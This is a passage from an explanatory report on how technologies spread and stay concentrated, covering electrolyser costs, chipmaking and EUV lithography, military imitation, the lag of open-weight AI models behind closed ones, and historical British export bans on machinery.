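2. Little adaptation to site. Solar modules and rooftop systems are the clearest comparison. Biomass power, which has to suit local fuel, has stayed expensive, as IIT Delhi notes in its summary of Malhotra and Schmidt's work. Nearly all of this evidence comes from energy.
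3. Few interdependent parts. Theory and the ranking of technologies agree here, but Malhotra and Schmidt compared only 12 technologies and had to judge how complex each one was.
4. Standard units. Mass production depends on them, and wind turbine makers moved over time from many local designs to common platforms. The American reactors are a warning that a standard design is not enough if everything around it gets more expensive.
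5. Large civilian demand. What the evidence supports is large demand from anyone. Military orders lowered costs during the war, and German and Spanish subsidies gave solar modules a market when they were still among the most expensive ways to generate electricity. Civilian buyers matter mainly because there are so many of them and they keep buying after a war or a subsidy ends.
6. Tolerable regulation. American nuclear costs rose sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the rules became stricter, and China's rules have been stable. But wages, management and supply chains differed too, and a few countries are too small a sample to separate them.
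7. Room below physical limits. This rests mostly on reasoning, since a product can't for long cost less than the materials and energy that go into it. The flat price of coal fits, as do those of oil and gas. McNerney's model simply assumes that costs can keep falling toward zero.

### The outlook for water electrolysers

Water electrolysers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They could supply low-carbon hydrogen for making fertiliser and steel, but it is not yet clear whether they will become cheap. Atouife and Jenkins divide the cost of an electrolyser project into three parts: the stack, where the water is split; supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks; and engineering, permits and construction.

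Stacks meet most of the conditions. They are modular, and factories can mass-produce them with little regard to where they will be installed. Of the two main commercial types, alkaline stacks use relatively cheap materials such as nickel, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium. The cost of PEM stacks therefore has less room to fall unless makers find a way to use less of both metals.

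The other two parts make up most of the capital cost, and they look more like rooftop solar. Labour, permits and regulation vary from place to place, so much of what a builder learns in one country may be of little use in another. Some suppliers sell modular systems that combine the stack with its supporting equipment, which would move more of the work into factories, though construction and permitting would still be local.

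Demand is the weakest point. By 2024 developers had announced 520 gigawatts of projects but had taken final investment decisions on only 20. Atouife and Jenkins assume that the cost of a stack falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, with a range of 15% to 25%. As a rough calculation, growth from 20 to 520 gigawatts (4.7 doublings) would bring that cost to about 35% of its starting level (26% to 47% across the range). If stacks were 40% of a project's cost and nothing else improved, the whole project would cost only about a quarter less. If capacity grew to just 60 gigawatts, stacks would still cost about 70% of the starting level.

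These figures also assume that every maker learns from every other, which may not be true. Chinese alkaline stacks already cost much less than Western ones, while PEM stacks cost about the same in both places. Suppose each of these four kinds starts with one gigawatt of experience, and buyers then add twelve gigawatts of Chinese alkaline stacks. If learning is fully shared, every maker's relevant experience quadruples from four gigawatts to sixteen and, at a 20% learning rate, all four kinds fall to 64% of their starting cost. If makers learn only from output of their own kind, Chinese alkaline stacks fall to 44% of their starting cost and the other three don't get cheaper. Limits on joint ventures, migration or exports of factory equipment would push the industry toward the second outcome.

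Alkaline stacks will therefore most likely become cheap, first from Chinese factories, while the cost of complete hydrogen plants falls more slowly and varies widely between countries. A country could then buy cheap stacks long before it could build a cheap plant around them, and it might never make the stacks itself at a competitive price.

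## Why some capacities stay with a few producers

Computer chips are already cheap to buy but very hard to make competitively, and water electrolysers may become so too. Transistor prices fell steeply for decades, and people own more than two billion personal computers. But the cost of a leading chip factory rose from about $200 million in 1983 to well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, according to the WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?*. Only three companies now make the most advanced chips.

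### Cheap chips from a handful of factories

The falling price of chips and the shrinking number of chipmakers are closely connected. A chipmaker has to build a factory, buy the machines and develop the manufacturing process before it sells anything, and the cost of doing so barely depends on how many chips it makes. Spread over hundreds of millions of chips, that cost adds little to the price of each one. A firm that sells far fewer can't match that price, however good its engineers are.

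Thompson and Spanuth (2021) report in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory, one that prints the smallest features then possible, rose by 11% a year over 25 years, or about 13% including process development. The chip market grew by only 5% a year. If each firm must keep fixed costs at the same share of revenue, these rates imply that the number of firms the market can support falls by about 7% a year, halving in a little over nine years. The actual number fell faster, from 25 firms in 2002–03 to 4 in 2014–16.

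AMD was one of the firms that gave up making its own chips. In 1991 its chairman, Jerry Sanders, said that "Real men have fabs" (chip factories). AMD later spun off its factories as a separate company, GlobalFoundries, which then stopped trying to make the next generation of chips. AMD now competes with Apple and Nvidia for space in the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

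Thompson and Spanuth extended these trends and calculated that the market would support only one leading-edge maker by some point between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as a reason to expect the trends to break. So far there are still three such makers, by McKinsey Global Institute's count. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2 nm" generation to market in early 2026, before TSMC. Demand has also grown much faster than 5%, largely because of AI. TechInsights expects the market for contract chipmaking to grow by 29% in 2026, and at that rate revenue grows faster than the cost of factories.

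Still, the three are far from equal. TSMC dominates the slightly older 3 nm generation, which AI chips moved to in late 2025 and 2026. The research firm TrendForce, quoted by LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes "a temporary single-supplier dynamic". The next big American project, a Texas factory planned by Tesla and SpaceX with Intel, would cost $55 billion in its initial phases alone, though it is unusually large.

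Newcomers making older generations of chips must compete with companies that built their factories when those chips were new and sold at high prices. These companies have since paid off much of their equipment and spent years reducing defects. McKinsey estimated that a new factory in Germany making 28 nm chips, which are widely used in cars and industrial machines, would produce finished wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) at about $4,000 each. A subsidy of around half the investment would lower that to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan.

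China has entered anyway, with heavy state support. Its capacity for the oldest and simplest chips now exceeds that of Taiwan and South Korea, and its prices for 28 nm-class chips are reportedly 25–30% lower than elsewhere. The ability to make chips at a given level of technology can therefore spread to a country willing to accept poor returns, even as fewer firms keep making the most advanced chips.

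### The only maker of EUV machines

The concentration is even greater one step up the supply chain. In lithography, a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength, or repeated exposures with older equipment. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells them. LaPedus gives a starting price of $180 million for the standard EUV machine and $400 million for the newest type.

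A rival to ASML would have to reproduce much more than one company's designs. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025 and spent €4.7 billion on research and development, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It had also planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, but Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

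In October 2026, ASML's chief executive said Chinese lithography companies posed no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an obvious interest in that view, and the claim about motivation is hard to believe when China's government is spending so much on chips. But the research group Epoch AI also thinks China probably won't produce such machines until after 2030.

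Even this monopoly has limits. TSMC plans to do without the $400 million machine through at least 2029 by getting more out of the standard EUV machine. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from buying any EUV machines, so it makes fairly advanced chips through repeated exposures with older machines. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely.

### Skill that documents do not carry

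Fixed costs explain why few firms choose to make advanced chips, but not why a rich state willing to lose money can't copy the leaders. Scholars of military technology have studied this question for longer, and they offer three main explanations.

One reason is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have not written down and perhaps could not. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that such skill was crucial to designing nuclear weapons. In a newspaper summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, expected the difficulty to be in producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the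 bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Britain's experience fits this account. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took almost six years to go from deciding to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, in October 1952. Britain also had much less money than the United States, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to a lack of skill.

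MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

The main historical evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, an American test from the 1960s that Nautilus describes from heavily redacted records. The Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. Within about three years they had one that the laboratory took seriously, which is good evidence that keeping the principles secret offers little protection. The experiment is weak evidence about the skill of making things, because the physicists worked only on paper, while most of the thousands of people at Los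 Alamos had been turning ideas into working objects.

Tacit knowledge seems to slow followers more than it stops them. Skilled people can carry it abroad, as they did with the gas centrifuge, and a determined newcomer can learn from its own failures. In chipmaking, McKinsey estimates that workers in Taiwan are roughly 30% more productive per hour than those in mainland China, although machines cost about the same everywhere. Experience probably accounts for part of that gap, but China still entered the market for older chips.

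### Money and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed another explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. Adopting it can be especially expensive if no civilian industry already makes the parts. An armed force may also have to change whom it recruits, how it trains them and what it sees as its job. An innovation that requires both a lot of money and a lot of organizational change should stay with a few adopters.

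Aircraft carriers are his clearest case. The ships are very expensive, and a navy that has one must still learn to launch, recover and protect its aircraft far from home. Britain pioneered the carrier, but between the world wars its navy saw carriers mainly as support for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little but requires a group to reorganise itself. Newer groups took it up, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

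This theory explains why an actor may fail to use a technology that it can easily buy, which tacit knowledge does not explain. Its weak point is how it measures organisational capacity. Horowitz used indicators that he could check in advance, such as an organisation's age and its spending on experiments, but he had only a few innovations to test them on. The theory also covers only whether an actor can adopt a technology, not whether it chooses to. Nuclear weapons cost a lot and require relatively little reorganisation, so rich states should be able to acquire them, yet West Germany and Japan never did.

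In chipmaking, the fall from 25 firms to 4 suggests that money matters. But money can't be the whole explanation if China is still behind after spending heavily.

### Complexity and the limits of imitation

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons are harder to imitate now because they are so much more complex. Scholars in their field commonly assume that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy the leader's results without paying for the research. Gilli and Gilli accept that this was once roughly true. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first modern big-gun battleship, in 1906, Germany soon built comparable ships. China, by contrast, was still struggling to match American fighter jets after decades of effort and extensive espionage.

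The parts of a complex machine affect each other in ways that no stolen blueprint fully describes. An imitator who makes one part slightly differently has to rework everything that depends on it, much as in the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues. The margin for error is also very small. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) noted that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and judged that China lagged in jet engines, aerospace software and stealth.

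They argue in part that greater complexity requires more tacit knowledge, the know-how that only experience can teach. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote the line "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen" from the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors.

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, largely agreed with them but raised several objections in The Diplomat (2019). He argued that governments restrict exports because technical barriers alone are not high enough, and that intellectual property law also slows followers. States also buy and sell advanced weapons, often along with some of the technology behind them, so a country can catch up without secretly copying anything. On this view, law and trade policy explain part of what looks like the effect of complexity.

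Events since 2019 have weakened the stronger forms of the argument. In 2021 China displayed its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines in place of Russian ones. In 2025 it flew a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from a new aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, which only one American ship had until then. That year Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Pakistan had used Chinese-made J-10 fighters to shoot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-built Rafale.

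This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity keeps followers out for good, though it does not prove that Chinese aircraft equal the best American ones. Engine life, stealth and software are mostly secret, and no American stealth fighter has fought a Chinese one. The time China took supports Gilli and Gilli's argument better. Germany had its first *Dreadnought*-type ship in service about three years after Britain, while the J-20 entered service about twelve years after the American F-22. The comparison is crude, but a twelve-year lead is very valuable to the country that holds it, partly because it gives that country time to make rules.

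### Chinese production of AI chips

Makers of AI chips face all of these obstacles at once. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for the American company Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Fewer and weaker chips leave Huawei with less than 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power.

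Memory is the tightest limit at present. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Huawei has relied on stocks of foreign memory, smuggled parts and a slower kind of memory. If it had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2030 output to reach only 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

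Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs. They used these measurements to work out how much power the buildings could use, and then how many chips they could hold. Their estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. Horinger is probably one of the largest sites in China, and only two others seem likely to match or slightly exceed it.

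In December 2026, however, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips from Huawei, another Chinese company, were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that during a two-hour period the system produced about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second for each stream of output. The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already stored the results for most of that input.

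Running a finished model is easier than training a new one. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Both companies seem to have lacked tacit knowledge, though that shortage may be easing. DeepSeek has now published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, so other firms can start from that code.

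Analysts disagree about how much Huawei still has to learn. Epoch AI considers its software years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's system of hardware and software already mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Huawei's software could be years behind and DeepSeek could still come to rely on it, because DeepSeek has unusually able engineers and a strong reason to make Huawei's chips work.

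Cost and technical difficulty are enough to limit leading-edge chipmaking to very few companies, even without export controls. American, European and Japanese firms can all buy machines from ASML, yet only three companies in the world make leading-edge chips. China's position is a poor test of whether chips are inherently hard to copy, because export controls also keep it from buying the best machines.

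### Whether it matters who makes a technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power usually depends more on how widely and deeply a country uses a general-purpose technology than on whether it invents the technology first or dominates the new industry that makes it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, improve over a long time and are used throughout the economy. If Ding is right, the ability to make such a technology matters less for national power than this section has so far assumed.

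Ding compares this account with the older view that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. The United States became the leading economy even though Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century and, by the older view, should have gained the most. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, the United States stayed ahead of Japan, which dominated important parts of the electronics industry and which many people had expected to take the lead. Ding's explanation is that American firms used computers across more of the economy.

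The evidence consists of a few long historical episodes in which many other things also changed, including population, resources and war. It also concerns economic power over decades, but a government that wants to stop a rival from building a weapon, or to cut off its supply of chips next year, has good reason to care who the producers are.

Ding's argument implies that a monopoly in production may be worth less than wide use of the product. If Taiwan makes the chips and a hundred countries use them well, most of the economic gain may go to the users. But a country can't use chips widely unless it can obtain enough of them. Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and a shortage of computing power limits how widely they can offer their models as well as how good those models are.

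## How leaders stay ahead while others catch up in AI

Chinese AI companies have far less computing power than American ones, but the best AI model available to download at the start of December 2026 was Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that this model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Moonshot, has published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run or change it. Makers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access as a service.

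Those three months are a frontier lag, the time a new level of AI performance takes to reach a wider class of models or hardware. Leaders can stay ahead even when the lag is short. Kimi had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1, but by December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's chosen index against Kimi's 337.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread quickly while the same few developers stay in front. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips deliver more computing operations (compute) per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Both improve what they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for its spending on compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test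 cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

Rising efficiency lets more actors afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and increases the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). Suppose a model gains some capability, such as writing working software, once its performance passes a certain level. Developers with the largest budgets reach that level first. As costs fall, mid-sized companies reach it too, and eventually so do academics and hobbyists. But by then, the same fall in costs has let the biggest spenders reach capabilities that nobody had before.

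Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. However, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and some specialised biological models could be dangerous without ever being expensive. Developers can also miss a capability in their own models, and outsiders may then discover it after it has spread.

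The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions quite holds. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some improvements secret, both of which lengthen their lead. But a developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone access to a model that few could have afforded to train.

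A lead can also shrink when performance on a task nears its ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no improvement. The performance effect then fades while the access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up. The leaders may still keep their customers, for instance by building their models into products that people already use.

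In a contest, a small lead can be enough to win. A trading firm whose model is only slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit, and a lawyer needs only to beat the lawyer on the other side. But as with supercomputers, a dangerous task that needs only a fixed level of performance is feasible for anyone who reaches that level, however far ahead the leaders are. The leaders' advantage therefore protects potential victims only if somebody uses it for defence.

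### What a sixfold fall in cost does

Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed result falls sixfold a year and that compute itself stays at the same price. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $16.7 million after one year and about $2.8 million after two. More generally, an actor with a fixed budget can afford the run after

years = ln(cost today / budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

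An actor with $10 million would wait about 15 months, one with $1 million would wait 2.6 years, and one with $10,000 would wait just over five years. These waits depend heavily on the rate of decline. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the actor with $1 million would wait five years.

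The performance effect is just as large. After two years, a laboratory that kept spending $100 million would get a result that would have cost $3.6 billion at the start. Leading laboratories have also raised their budgets. The compute behind the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers the whole industry, and much of the new capacity runs finished models, so it is only a loose guide to what any one laboratory spends on training.

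If a leader's budget grew 2.5-fold a year, from $100 million to $625 million in two years, followers with constant budgets would fall further behind. A follower spending $10 million a year would start about 10 months behind the leader and be about 18 months behind two years later, even though everything it wanted to copy kept getting cheaper.

The measured lags have not grown in this way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead given how much more compute their makers have, according to 4o4-ai's *my bets on open models mid 2026*. The followers must be getting help from more than falling costs. They may be raising their budgets, or learning from published research or the leaders' models.

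### How far behind the followers are

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

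Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of it to hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that are not public.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking more directly, by giving models 70 short tasks and then having them attack simulated networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched on the short tasks closed models released four months earlier, but on the networks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer networks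 than tasks.

| What the test compares | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months | AISI |
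| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General ability on a consumer graphics card (August 2025) | A year or less | Epoch AI |

The last row measures something different from the others. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than one consumer card has, so most people who download them must rent or buy more powerful hardware. A model that fits on a single card can run at home, where no cloud company can see it. The estimate is more than a year old, a long time in this field.

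Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents at advertised prices.

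### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers know which public benchmarks people will judge them by, and they can train their models on similar questions. That is probably one reason the lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private tests may also measure harder things.

The measured lag depends heavily on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, then only about two months old, on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. GLM-5.3 therefore showed no lag on that test, but Barry's broader index puts it six to seven months behind.

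Sources disagree even about how far behind open models were in the past. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, counting from GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which uses a different set of tests for each period, has open models matching GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release.

Lambert thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. His newsletter, Interconnects, also describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A benchmark written last year won't include those tasks. AISI, however, may have slightly underestimated the open models it tested, because it did little to get the best performance out of them.

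A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, was roughly at the level reached before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

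Unreleased models complicate the measurement further because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached a given score privately before they released anything. A comparison of which company or country is ahead should measure the lag from the day a laboratory has a working model, which makes it longer than the public lag. For somebody who runs a hospital network, the lag starts when defenders can use the model or at least learn what it can do, because a model that stays inside a laboratory doesn't help the hospital prepare.

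Distillation may shorten the lag. A developer distils a leader's model by training its own model on the answers, and so gets some of the benefit of the leader's spending without paying for it. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign companies of secretly distilling American models. It said the copies appear comparable on some benchmarks but do not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

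Moonshot attributes the strength of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own design innovations. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro is evidence against the idea that Chinese progress depends on distillation, because it appeared after American companies had tightened their defences against it. The timing offers some support for this view, but Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the new defences work. If distillation does matter a lot, leaders have some control over the lag, since nobody can distil a model that its developer hasn't let them use.

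### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argued in 2025 that governments should treat the lag between a worrying capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide release as a limited buffer for adaptation. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval a critical period. Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

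The best argument for this approach comes from the access effect. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce has to monitor more and more actors with smaller and smaller computers, and one failure may be enough to end the scarcity, because nobody can recall published weights. Preparation lasts longer, because a software flaw that a company has repaired stays repaired however many people later acquire a model that could have found it. Defenders can also use the leaders' models, which are better than the attackers', and large developers can afford to run many more copies of them.

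In 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to everyone. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They write that GLM-5.3 has since reached a comparable level. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of a competitor, and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was closer to the closed models that preceded Mythos Preview. Either way, the defenders had a head start of some months.

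Z.ai created a much smaller buffer by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and giving selected security partners early access, Axios reported. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have also urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business argues in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies did so because they no longer believe anyone can restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users.

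But finding 10,000 vulnerabilities does not repair them, and repairs take time to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that a published fix can help an attacker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to users. From that code, GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and how to exploit them in six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. To make good use of a lag of a few months, defenders have to deliver repairs faster as well as find flaws faster.

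### Capabilities that may have no defence

Preparation only helps if there is something useful to prepare. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, questions whether there always is. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many good balls and some mixed ones, but so far no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home from simple materials.

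In such a world, it would not help much that almost everybody is decent. If a million people could each destroy a city, and one in a million tried each year, the world should expect about one attempt a year. With ten million such people, it should expect about ten. A cheap weapon may not have a cheap defence, and without one, a warning of six months or even sixty years is of limited use. Bostrom argued that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the urn contains no black ball, though he did not claim to know that it contains one. He also argued that surviving a black ball might take extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, both of which he recognised as dangerous.

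Pilz and colleagues give a less extreme example from AI. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The leaders' advantage doesn't provide protection in such a case, and Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities. They also suggest controls on the physical things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. These controls might work even when the knowledge is everywhere, much as the scarcity of material has helped to limit nuclear weapons.

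Toner's and Bostrom's arguments fit different capabilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. The case for preparing is strong for hacking, despite the problem with published fixes, because software owners can repair flaws. It is weaker for engineered pathogens. But governments may not know which kind of capability they are dealing with until the lag is nearly over, so Pilz and colleagues want them to have the means of restriction ready beforehand.

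Restricting access to compute could delay others further, but the access effect limits how long. If costs fall sixfold a year, an authority that monitors only training runs above $10 million will, after about 15 months, miss runs that reproduce a capability that first cost $100 million. Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute have the same weakness.

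## What export bans and licences have achieved

Governments have tried to keep important machines out of foreign hands for more than three hundred years, so there is a long record of what the effort achieves. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three premises that must hold if controls on fast computers are to be effective:

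1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a fast computer. Without one, a country can't solve them, or can solve them only very poorly.
2. Some of the countries that worry the exporting government have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. Fast computers have features that make them possible to control.

The same test applies to a spinning machine or a gas centrifuge. It is harder to pass than it looks, because a country with the engineers to use an advanced machine well may also have the engineers to build one. All three premises can also be true when officials write a rule and false a few years later.

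### Britain's machines and artisans

An Act of 1696 banned the export of English machines for making silk stockings. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists half a dozen more Acts on textile equipment that Parliament had passed by 1786, along with others for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. British law also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades, collecting tools and samples and luring experienced English workmen to France. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes a series of British Acts as the response to such efforts.

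A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, applied the ban's penalties to anyone who loaded cotton, iron or steel machinery, or a part, model or plan of it, onto a ship not bound directly for a British or Irish port. Whoever sued the offender kept half of the forfeited money. Shippers could still legally send machines along the coast. William Gladstone, who moved the repeal of the machinery ban in 1843, told Parliament that this coastal trade gave smugglers ample opportunity, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

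Customs also lacked the staff to examine every outgoing parcel, because Britain had no general system of export duties. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. A seized piece was worthless without the rest, and the owner could often buy it back for a nominal sum and export it after all. In 1825 a member of Parliament cited the officers' evidence that they found it very hard to tell banned machines from permitted ones (Hansard). Smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's article.

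Workers were even harder to stop. In 1817 a cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, wrote to his mother from Boston that customs officers there had asked how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse blaming whoever imposes an oath, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

Jeremy, who worked through the Board of Trade's records, concluded that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Parliament let artisans leave from 1824 but kept the ban on many machines, and the Board could license exceptions. Some exporters then spread the goods under one licence over several shipments, in pieces that officers couldn't easily identify. This made it hard to check that they were sending only what the licence allowed.

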